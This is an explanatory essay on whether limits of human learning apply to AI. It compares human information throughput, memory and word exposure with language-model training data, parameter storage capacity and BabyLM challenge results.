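# Do the limits of human learning apply to artificial intelligence?

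## What it means for a learning limit to carry over from people to machines

A learning limit is a constraint on how quickly a learner can gain knowledge or skill, how little evidence it can learn from, or how long it can retain what it learns. People take in speech and print slowly, forget much of it, need years of schooling before they can contribute anything new, and lose most of what they know when they die. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also learn, but they use different hardware and procedures, so a human limit may apply to them too, disappear, or be replaced by one that people don't have.

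In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020) traces much of human thinking to three limits. A person has limited time, a single brain with fixed computing capacity, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. Machines need not share any of these limits. Their builders can buy more processors, supply the equivalent of many lifetimes of experience, and copy what one system has learned directly to another. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala asks what fundamental limits apply to AI and how far it could improve on human expertise.

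### How a language model learns

Most of the comparison concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is set by an adjustable number called a parameter, or weight. Text enters the network as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word each.

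The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The program then repeats this with more text. The network picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason as by-products, because they help with prediction. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Trinity Large, a recent open model with 400 billion parameters, was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens of text (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026).

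Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer without an example to copy, a person or an automatic check scores it, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, but Patel (2026) points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that one common reinforcement learning method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

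In-context learning changes the signals passing through a network but not its weights. For example, a user types in an invented notation with a worked example, and the model applies it for the rest of the session. Leading models can often do this from a single example, according to *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The model loses what it learned when the session ends, unless another program saves notes and feeds them back in next time.

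A person's learning has no such stages. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe a toddler with a new toy, who may poke at it at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions, or stop and daydream about what else the toy could do. The child chooses among these ways of learning and switches at will. For an AI model, engineers choose the data, set the order of the stages and define the rewards. The paper's claim that such models learn "essentially *nothing*" once in use is a little too strong, since they can learn in context and developers continue to fine-tune them after release. But developers decide when to do this and on what data, and a model that meets unfamiliar conditions after deployment cannot adapt to them as a new employee would.

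### Progress per hour, per example and per unit of computation

People say that machines learn faster than humans, and also that humans learn faster than machines. Both are right, because "learning rate" can mean progress per hour, progress per example, or progress per unit of computation. (Engineers also use the phrase for the size of the steps in which training changes the weights, which is a separate matter.)

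Griffiths calculated that a person speaking without pause at 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 years to get through the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. At the same pace, Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens would take roughly 160,000 years, assuming three quarters of a word per token. Pretraining processes text on that scale in weeks or months, so a machine learning English from nothing gets through far more text per hour than a person could.

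AI learns far less from each example than people do. A five-year-old who talks fluently has heard at most about 60 million words. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that language models receive 1,000 to 100,000 times as much language input as people. Progress per example is usually called sample efficiency, and it is higher when a learner needs fewer examples to reach a given level.

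Progress per unit of computation is harder to compare between people and machines, because there is no agreed figure for how many arithmetic operations a brain performs. The comparison is easy between two machines. Suppose one model reads four billion words once, and another reads one billion words four times. Both do the same amount of arithmetic. The LessWrong post reports that rereading, up to about four passes, lowers a model's error almost as much as fresh text would. The rereading model is therefore nearly four times as efficient per example and slightly worse per unit of computation. Developers have mostly preferred fresh text anyway, because it was plentiful and gave slightly better results for the same computation.

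A per-example figure also depends on where the counting starts. Patel says a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that the teenager is only being "fine-tuned", after about two decades of pretraining on seeing, moving and dealing with other people. In statistical terms, the teenager has a strong prior, meaning what a learner knows or assumes before seeing the data. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to the post, accepted this point but still saw a difference: no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours.

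### Where a human limit comes from

Griffiths's "limited time" covers both a short life and a shortage of data, and a machine can have one without the other. A short life comes from having a body, but a shortage of data may come from the world. Sorting limits by cause helps to tell which ones carry over to machines. The four possible causes are the body, the learning method, the information in the evidence, and the outside world.

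A nurse revising for an exam has to stop at midnight because she needs sleep. Her nerve cells are also slow, firing at most some hundreds of times a second, and because people die, Griffiths notes, whatever a person learns has to fit into well under a million hours. These limits come from the body, not from the nature of learning. Chips do not sleep, and a file of weights outlasts the machine that holds it. Griffiths remarks that being destroyed need not be a bad outcome for a system that can pass its data to another copy of itself. Machines have physical limits too. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, against more than 1,100 for the servers that typically run a leading language model, and this restricts what the car's software can hold. But an engineer can replace that computer with a bigger one, which isn't possible with a brain.

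The learning method is a different kind of cause. Suppose two pupils with similar brains practise the same piano piece for half an hour a day. One plays it through from the top each time, while the other works on the four bars she keeps getting wrong and learns the piece sooner. Algorithms differ in the same way. Sirovatka and colleagues trained Trinity Large with Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's weights in response to its errors, and credit it with higher sample efficiency than AdamW, the rule in common use. So the amount of data a network needs depends partly on the rule.

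How far better algorithms can move this limit is disputed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that present algorithms need a great deal of data but expects AI systems that are superb researchers to design a highly sample-efficient replacement, which nobody has yet. The LessWrong post is more skeptical of optimizers like Muon, because researchers spent a decade proposing successors to Adam, on which AdamW is based, and Adam is still widely used in the largest training runs. In either case, a machine shares the weaknesses and strengths of the human learning method only if it uses that method, so it does not automatically get human sample efficiency.

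The limits set by evidence apply to people and machines alike. Suppose a friend tosses a coin twice and gets heads both times, and you wonder whether it has two heads. A two-headed coin always gives this result and a fair one gives it one time in four, so the tosses multiply the odds of a two-headed coin by four. That factor is the same for a child, a professor and an AI system. Raising it to 1,024 would take ten heads in a row, which means eight more tosses. A learner who knows that the friend shops at joke shops will guess better, but only because of a prior, and a well-founded prior has to come from earlier experience, other people or evolution.

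The essay *Limits to Learning* argues that data sets a fundamental limit to intelligence "no matter its substrate". It treats the board game Go as an exception. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human play in days because it could generate as much data as it needed by playing against itself. The rules of Go settle everything there is to know about the game, so computation can replace observation, which is not true of most subjects. The essay is right that the limit exists, but how close people are to it is much less clear. The newsletter Noahpinion quotes a conjecture that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", that smart people are already not far short of that bound, and that machines would gain mainly from speed and memory. The conjecture may be true, but the existence of a limit does not show how much of what can be learned from evidence people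 already learn.

Some questions also need a particular kind of evidence. Dupoux and colleagues note that systems that learn purely by observation struggle to tell causes from correlations. The remedy is often to change something and watch what follows, and the outside world limits how quickly that can happen. A gardener who wants to know whether a pear tree will fruit in the shade has to plant one and wait some years. A thousand gardeners can test a thousand varieties at once, but none of them will see fruit any earlier.

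AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, still depended on slow experiments. It predicts a structure in seconds and covered all 200 million known proteins within a year, but it learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over thirty to forty years with costly equipment, as its co-creator Demis Hassabis explains in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). DeepMind had earlier trained its systems on games partly to avoid this kind of wait, since a game allows any amount of practice in safety, as Hassabis said in an interview published for Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026). A game can be simulated exactly because people write its rules, but a simulation of a living cell has to be built from measurements of cells and then checked against more measurements.

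The limits set by evidence and the outside world apply to every learner because they don't depend on the learner. Two coin tosses carry the same information whatever brain, chip or algorithm processes them, and a pear tree grows no faster. But most human limits have mixed causes. A surgeon's training takes many years partly because surgeons sleep, partly because of how hospitals teach, and partly because some conditions are rare and the results of an operation can take months to become clear. A machine might avoid a large share of those years but still need the rest.

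### The human mind as an existence proof

People are the standard of comparison because there is no other. Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, because the brain is "the only existence proof that we know of so far". He studied neuroscience partly to find ideas for algorithms. Other definitions differ, notably on whether learning has to be efficient.

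Human learning is an existence proof that a physical system, given the right prior, can acquire language from tens of millions of words and go on to learn physics or law within a single lifetime. General intelligence therefore does not require trillions of words. But the human case does not show that a general intelligence must sleep, forget or spend twenty years growing up, or that any algorithm now in use will match what the brain does.

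Some of what seems essential to intelligence may be a way of coping with humans' limited computation. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using memorised sequences and intermediate goals such as finishing one side. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves from every position, but these solutions are stored in a gigantic lookup table and have little structure that anyone could learn. On this account, solvers break a problem into subgoals because their computation is limited, and a solver with enough computation could plan directly to the solution.

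At least one limit applies to any finite mind. Hassabis cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all conceivable problems. A method that does well on the problems of this world does worse on problems from worlds that lack this world's regularities. Brains are specialised in this sense, and any machine will be too.

It is also somewhat unclear what the human example proves. *Limits to Learning* credits most of human ability to culture. It argues that a person who grew up without a counting culture would go a lifetime without thinking of something as simple as counting to a hundred. It concludes that an individual human is barely, if at all, more intelligent than a chimpanzee. That goes too far, because the essay also describes human brains as genetically adapted to absorb culture, which is surely a difference in the ability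 to learn. Still, the known example of general intelligence is a brain that grew up among other people and their accumulated discoveries, and nobody has seen what a human brain could do without them.

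## How fast people take in and store knowledge, and how fast machines do

Griffiths observed that everything a person learns has to fit into well under a million hours. How much they can learn in that time depends on how quickly they take things in. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses gather about a billion.

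A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers can single out one item among about a million. The game Twenty Questions gives a first hint of how fast people think. If the guesser usually wins, the other player must have been choosing from about a million things, which is a choice of about 20 bits. The choice took a few seconds, so the player was thinking at 10 bits per second or less.

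### The ten-bit estimate

The main example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. That is two words a second, or ten keystrokes at five characters per word. A keyboard has several dozen keys, so it is tempting to credit each keystroke with five or six bits, but English is too predictable for that. A reader who has got as far as "yesterd" already knows the next two letters. Once the preceding text is taken into account, a character of English carries only about 1 bit, which gives:

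2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Meister put it another way in an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, saying that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Typists rely on the predictability of English, since they slow down sharply when copying random characters. 120 words a minute is also unusually fast. Volunteers in the Finnish study behind that figure averaged 51, according to The New York Times (2024), which works out to about 4 bits per second.

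Slow fingers don't seem to be the cause. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Specifying one arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits, and one top competitor needed 5.5 seconds of inspection, so he took in 11.8 bits per second before making a single move of the solution. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other activities:

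| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Professional play of the video game StarCraft | 10 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The rates range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, so "ten" is only an order of magnitude. The estimate for speaking is three times the estimate for listening, although both carry the same kind of message. Part of that gap probably comes from how each study allowed for the predictability of language. Even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with what the senses supply. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the eye's six million cones can together transmit about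 1.6 billion.

The figure measures throughput, which is different from learning. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as the amount of uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second. A typist can copy a whole chapter and remember none of it. The memory contests come closer to measuring learning. In the card event, contestants look through a shuffled deck and must wait until five minutes after first seeing it to recall the order. One champion memorized the order, which contains 226 bits, in under 13 seconds. But these contestants are trained specialists who imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the cards along the route.

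### What critics dispute

The estimate leaves out much of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. His objection also matters for learning, because children have to learn to walk, and a measure that excludes walking leaves out that part of their learning.

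Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, estimated the information rate of posture at about 465 bits per second. It assumed 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second. The estimate is too high because it treats every position as equally likely at each sample, regardless of the previous one, whereas a knee's position now largely determines where it will be a moment later. Estimating the typist's rate from the number of keys, without accounting for how predictable English is, would be the same mistake. The real rate is lower, though it may still be well above 10 bits per second.

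*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* points out that the existing estimates all come from people acting through a natural body on a fixed task, so they do not directly show what a brain wired to a computer could do. Zheng and Meister predict that the rate would still be about 10 bits per second, and they suggest that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, could use a telephone instead. The speedcubing result supports their prediction, since the inspection phase needs little movement. The implants they describe were slower than fingers. One from 2021 decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second.

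Why people are so slow remains unexplained. Individual nerve cells are fast enough, since a cell in the cortex that fires only a few times a second transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. The slowness seems to come from how the brain organises its work. The retina sends about a million signals in parallel, but a guest at a party can follow only one conversation, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister discuss the evolutionary explanation that brains began as devices for steering an animal towards food. An animal is only ever in one place, so it needed to solve only one navigation problem at a time. This is plausible, but it does not explain what in the brain's wiring imposes this limit today.

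### What people keep

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much an adult has learned about the English language. They compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning and counted the reduction in bits. Their best guess was 12.5 million, made up as follows:

| Kind of knowledge | Calculation | Bits |
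|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words × 10 bits | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit | 12,000,000 |
| Frequency of words | 40,000 words × 2 bits | 80,000 |
| Grammar | Choosing the right sentence structures among the possible ones | 697 |

Meanings account for 96% of the total and are the hardest part to measure. Mollica and Piantadosi imagine a space with hundreds of dimensions in which every possible meaning has a place. Learning the word "accordion" narrows its meaning from anywhere in the space to a small region, though the learner may still be unsure whether a concertina counts. From the distances between 10,000 nouns in a lexical database, they estimate that this narrowing takes between half a bit and two bits of information per dimension. Earlier research put the number of dimensions at 100 to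 500, and their best guess uses 300.

Other parts of the estimate have firmer support. To test how well people know word frequencies, the researchers asked 251 online participants which of two words was more common. Participants chose correctly 76.6% of the time, about what we would expect if people sorted words into four frequency bands, and picking one of four bands takes two bits.

The total ranges from about 800,000 to 41 million bits, depending on the assumptions. The low figure is based on the assumption that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept. That matching still takes more than half a million bits. All these figures measure the information needed to pick out the right result from a set of possible ones, not how the brain physically stores a language. A learner who began with better assumptions would need less information.

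Spread over 18 years, the 12.5 million bits of language knowledge come to about 1,900 bits a day. A person awake for 16 hours at 10 bits per second has a throughput of 576,000 bits, about 300 times as much. The comparison is loose, because most of that throughput goes into doing things, and children learn much else besides language. Even so, if the estimates are roughly right, learning a language takes years because the child has to work out what words mean from scattered and ambiguous evidence, not because the conscious channel has too little capacity.

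In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the total size of long-term memory, using several methods to work out how much people must have stored to perform as well as they do on memory tests. For one method, he assumed that the brain gives each picture a random code. If the codes were too short, new pictures would often match an old code by accident, and people would wrongly report having seen them. He could therefore estimate the length of the codes from people's accuracy. Mollica and Piantadosi report that this method gave 10 to 14 bits per picture, and that all his methods gave a total on the order of a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. Over 70 years that is roughly 39,000 bits a day. Other researchers have criticised his approach in detail, and it counts only what affects performance on such tasks.

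Zheng and Meister use the rate at which people take in information to estimate the most a person could learn. Someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting, would collect about 30 billion bits, just under 4 gigabytes. One objection is that the brain may also learn from sights and sounds that never reach awareness. Zheng and Meister reply with experiments in which researchers raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes. The stripes reduced the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, and a brain that adapted perfectly to this would have gained only about 2 bits. This example is too narrow to answer the objection. The walkers in Sauerbrei's example have learned to balance on two legs, which surely takes more than a few bits, and nobody has shown how much of that learning is subject to the limit of 10 bits per second. So 4 gigabytes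 is a sensible ceiling for conscious learning, but perhaps not for everything a brain learns.

The brain does not seem to be short of storage space. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At an estimated 5 bits each, they could in principle hold around 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times the 4-gigabyte ceiling.

### How much each round of practice adds

Counting bits works less well for skills such as solving equations, where researchers usually measure how accuracy improves with practice. In *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate* (2023), Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million observations in 27 datasets from online courses, tutoring programs and educational games, covering mathematics, science and languages from elementary school to college. The typical student began a skill with about 65% of answers correct and gained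 about 2.5 percentage points with each practice opportunity, reaching 80% after about seven.

Their statistical model gives every student a starting level and a learning rate:

log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

Students' starting levels varied a lot. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) report that a student at the 25th percentile for initial knowledge needed about 13 practice opportunities to reach 80% accuracy, while one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. Learning rate made much less difference: a student at the 25th percentile needed 8 opportunities, and one at the 75th needed 7. This suggests that students who seem to learn fast have mostly started with more knowledge.

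Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found much the same pattern in 821,890 observations of over 15,000 students working on six mathematics topics. All three work for Carnegie Learning, whose tutoring program supplied the data. The learning rates were less uniform than the title suggests. In the topic with the widest spread, students at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by about 0.12, compared with an average rate of 0.45.

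Lee and colleagues then refitted the original model to 26 of the original datasets and found that the regularity depended on which attempts they included. Learners usually improve quickly at first and then level off, but the model fits one straight line per student. A line through 200 attempts, most of them on the level part, is flatter than a line through the first ten. In one college dataset, 16% of the practice sequences contained 80% of the observations, so these long, flat stretches dominated the results. When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated variation in learning rate rose by a median of 118% across the 20 datasets where the test was possible. The average learning rate rose by a median of only 18%, and variation in initial knowledge barely changed.

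The educator Justin Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper* that the model also ignores what students learn from the lesson before they start the exercises. A student who understands most of the material from the explanation and needs few exercises can have the same learning rate in the model as one who understood little and had to practise much longer.

*Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* provides some evidence for similar learning rates, using a different method. In its four laboratory experiments, people learned sequences of movements without deliberate study. Everyone learned, but nobody was consistently better at it than the others, although participants did differ reliably in processing speed and working memory. The researchers suspect that the brain's basic mechanism for changing its connections runs at a similar speed in everyone. That may be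 true of movement sequences, but it doesn't establish that students learn algebra at similar rates. How much students differ in learning rate remains unsettled. The reanalysis does not overturn the findings that they differ greatly in what they know at the start and need several corrected attempts at each skill.

### Reading and storage in machines

A training run that processed Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens in two months would average about 3.3 million tokens, or 2.5 million words, a second. Someone listening to a lecture at 160 words a minute hears fewer than three words a second, so the machine would process language almost a million times as fast.

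To train a language model quickly, engineers divide the text into batches, and thousands of chips process different passages from a batch at the same time. They then adjust the weights once for the whole batch, so the model cannot use what it learns from one passage when processing another in the same batch.

Researchers can also measure how much a network stores. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained models on invented biographies with details such as birth dates, universities and employers. They generated these details at random, so they knew exactly how many bits the biographies contained. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

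In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of random symbols, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. With ordinary text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then relied more on general patterns. The two capacities differ partly because storing a fact that the training text expresses in sentences is a different task from reproducing a random string.

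At 2 bits per parameter, Trinity Large's 400 billion parameters could hold about 100 gigabytes, roughly 25 times the ceiling for a century of conscious human learning. This is a large extrapolation, since both groups measured much smaller models. At the same rate, Landauer's billion bits would fit into 500 million parameters, and Mollica and Piantadosi's 12.5 million bits into about 6 million. However, no network of 6 million parameters has an adult's command of English, because parameters have to process language as well as store knowledge of it.

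By the same measure, the brain uses its connections inefficiently. If Landauer was right, it stores about one bit for every 100,000 synapses. Zheng and Meister suggest that this spare capacity lets the brain use wasteful storage methods or keep many redundant copies.

The single stream of conscious thought, like the need for sleep and the fixed size of the brain, is a biological limit that does not apply to machines. Zheng and Meister note that programs play StarCraft against people in tournaments only if the organisers slow them to a human rate of action. The number of repetitions needed to learn something depends instead on the learning method, and current machines need more than people do. The card champion could hold 226 bits for several minutes after one look at the deck. A language model can also repeat the order of a deck after one reading, as long as the text remains in its current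 input. But Allen-Zhu and Li needed hundreds of exposures to get facts into a model's weights. More chips speed up those exposures but don't reduce the number needed.

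## How much language children and models need

Toddlers, like machines, need many repetitions, and they hear common words many times before they say them. Researchers have compared the two mostly on language, where they can count the words each receives.

### Counting the words

In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) pooled transcripts of recordings from 42 children and estimated that they heard about 1,537 words of adult speech an hour. At 12 waking hours a day, that is about 561,000 words a month, or 20 million by a child's third birthday. The amount varies widely between households, and a child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.7 times as much as the average child.

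Frank's 2023 article estimates that children hear between 6 million and 60 million words by age five. The lower figure is for a child who hears little speech, only 100,000 words a month. By age 20, someone who reads two or three books a week may have taken in 400 million words.

Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, but Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, put current models at around 10 trillion words. Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens come to nearly 13 trillion words, and GPT-3's 500 billion tokens to about 375 billion. Dividing those two totals by four estimates for people gives very different ratios:

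| Person | Words received | GPT-3's multiple | Trinity Large's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 63,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 6,300 | 210,000 |
| Well-read 20-year-old | 400 million | 940 | 32,000 |
| 13-year-old, highest estimate | 1 billion | 375 | 13,000 |

For Trinity Large alone, the ratio runs from 13,000 to about 2 million. The estimate of a billion words for a 13-year-old is the top of a range from Mayer Martins and colleagues, who extrapolated it from a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues. It is probably too high, because *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites the same study for 2 million to 7 million words a year, which adds up to only 26 million to 91 million over 13 years.

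The ratio also depends on what the learner has to be able to do. Models like Trinity Large are trained to do more than talk like a five-year-old, and they also learn programming and law. A fairer test might be whether the learner can pick up something new from the current conversation, as a child does with the rules of a board game. Frank (2023) pointed out that even children who hear very little speech can do this. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the internal circuits that language models need for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. That is 30 to 60 times the 60 million words of a talkative household, a much smaller gap than 210,000 times. Those circuits may not be enough for learning a board game, though, so the real figure for that skill is probably higher.

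### The BabyLM challenge

Researchers can test how much text a model needs by training a new one on roughly as much language as a child receives. This is more direct than comparing the totals for existing models and children, because developers have little reason to use less text than they have. The annual BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, is a competition based on this method. The organisers fix the amount of text, and teams may change almost everything else.

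*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current BabyLM rules. The two English tracks limit training text to 10 million and 100 million words. The organisers supply a corpus in which 28% of the words come from conversations with children, and the rest from children's books, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and adult conversation. Teams may use their own text instead if they stay within the word limit.

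Since 2025 the rules have also capped the number of words a model can process in training, counting repeats, at ten times the size of the corpus. Earlier rounds had no such cap, and in 2024 entries that used more computation tended to score higher, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). The organisers considered hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child.

The main grammar test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. Individual people score close to 90%, and their combined judgements reach 96%.

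*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results from the first three rounds and related studies. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, had the best BLiMP scores, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. It learns both to predict the next token and to fill in blanks using the words on either side.

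Charpentier and colleagues report that in 2025 some entries, though trained on a small amount of text, came close to the BLiMP score of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The same entries fell short of both Llama and people on a set of language-understanding tasks, which include judging whether one sentence follows from another. In another paper at the 2025 workshop, models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

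Progress from year to year has been modest. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most consistent gains in the first round came from new architectures, new training objectives, cleaner text and better-tuned settings. Two years after that round, no new entry on the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' versions of GPT-BERT on the combined score.

The 2026 grammar scores are lower than the earlier records. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard by 6 May was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten entries on the 10-million-word track, which scored between 67% and 73% on 8 September. The conditions had changed, so the lower scores don't mean that the field went backwards. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports a score of 72%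 for the organisers' own 10-million-word version of GPT-BERT, whereas the team behind the 81% version had chosen its own mixture of texts under rules that did not limit repetition.

The leaderboard ranks entries by their average score on nine measures, which cover grammar, everyday knowledge, and how well a model's predictions match human reading times and the order in which children learn words. An autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed the two highest-scoring entries in Yang and colleagues' comparison, which averaged 42.25 and 42.02. The best entry from another team averaged 41.80. One of Qiushi Engine's methods was to rewrite passages in fewer words and use the words saved for other material.

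The models differ only slightly in that average, but their abilities are uneven. On a test of physical common sense, the ten entries scored between 36% and 41%, close to the 37.5% expected from guessing. They also did badly at tracking objects, where the best score was 29%. This task requires a model to work out, for instance, that a key is in the box after someone moves it there from the drawer.

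Changes to the network itself still help with grammar. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) added a mechanism that handles the relations between words separately from the words' own features. A network with this mechanism scored higher on BLiMP than a standard network trained on the same 10 million words, with some of the largest gains in subject-verb agreement. Their best model trained on 100 million words ranked sixth of 55 entries.

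Feedback can also replace some text. Mayer Martins and colleagues had a small model complete stories while a larger one graded them for readability, coherence and creativity. After 1 million words of input in this stage, a model pretrained on 90 million words earned higher grades than one pretrained on 500 million. This comparison overstates the saving, because the grader was trained on far more text than any child receives, and the grades served as both the training reward and the measure of success. Scores on most of the BabyLM tests barely changed, although object tracking rose from 30% to 33%.

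### Models trained on one family's speech

BabyLM compares models trained on the same quantity of text. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) instead trained the same models on different sets of text. They used transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, recorded by cameras that children aged 6 to 36 months wore at home. The amount of text per family ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens. The researchers trained GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, each in two sizes, on each family's transcripts separately, then on mixtures of families and on all 20 together.

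Grammar improved with the amount of text. On a test similar to BLiMP but limited to words common in speech to children, models trained on data from a single family averaged 55% to 58%, depending on the design. Models trained on all 2.8 million tokens averaged 63% to 67%. Knowledge of the world did not improve. On a test that in effect required choosing which of two continuations made sense in a given situation, every design stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing.

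These models were trained on much less language than the children heard. At Frank's rate of 561,000 words a month, the largest family's transcripts cover about a month of listening, and those of all 20 families together cover less than half a year. The experiment therefore cannot show what a model would learn from everything one child hears in three years.

Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million tokens of simple dialogues between children and adults, written by GPT-4. These models' scores rose steadily on every test, including world knowledge. The researchers suggest that talk at home may be too narrow to teach much about the wider world, and that books and outings could fill the gap. That is plausible, but GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of text before it wrote the dialogues, so they may contain knowledge that is missing from parents' small talk.

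Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families scored several percentage points apart. The datasets that produced better models tended to have stronger associations between neighbouring words and more varied sequences of nouns, verbs and other word classes. The researchers tested 175 such features on only 25 datasets, so some of these correlations could easily be due to chance.

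Children showed some tendency to learn words earlier when a model assigned those words higher probability. However, a regression using the models' probabilities predicted the age at which children learn particular words no better than one using a count of how often each word occurred.

### Where the grammar breaks down

By about age five, children have heard some 50 million words and process syntax much as adults do. Bazin and colleagues therefore treated a score near 90% as human-level performance. They found that models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach that score on any of the syntax tests they reviewed.

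The shortfall is largest for constructions that children seldom hear. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who relied on word order might move the first and say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Models trained on conversations with children did not reliably follow the clause-based rule. On a 2026 test built around such constructions, GPT-2 scored 65% after 10 million words. It did little better than guessing on the questions when trained on fewer than 100 million words, regardless of what the text contained.

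More text on a similar scale doesn't seem to solve this. Much of the improvement on BLiMP comes within the first 10 million words of training. Models that do well on a construction after 10 million words tend to do about as well on it after 100 million, and the constructions they fail on often remain difficult.

This matters for an old dispute in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear is compatible with too many possible grammars, so children must be born with constraints that guide them to the right one. Some researchers have said that language models refute this, since they learn syntax without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues reply that the models that learn syntax have received far more text than a human could. They add, correctly, that the failure of current small models does not prove Chomsky right either.

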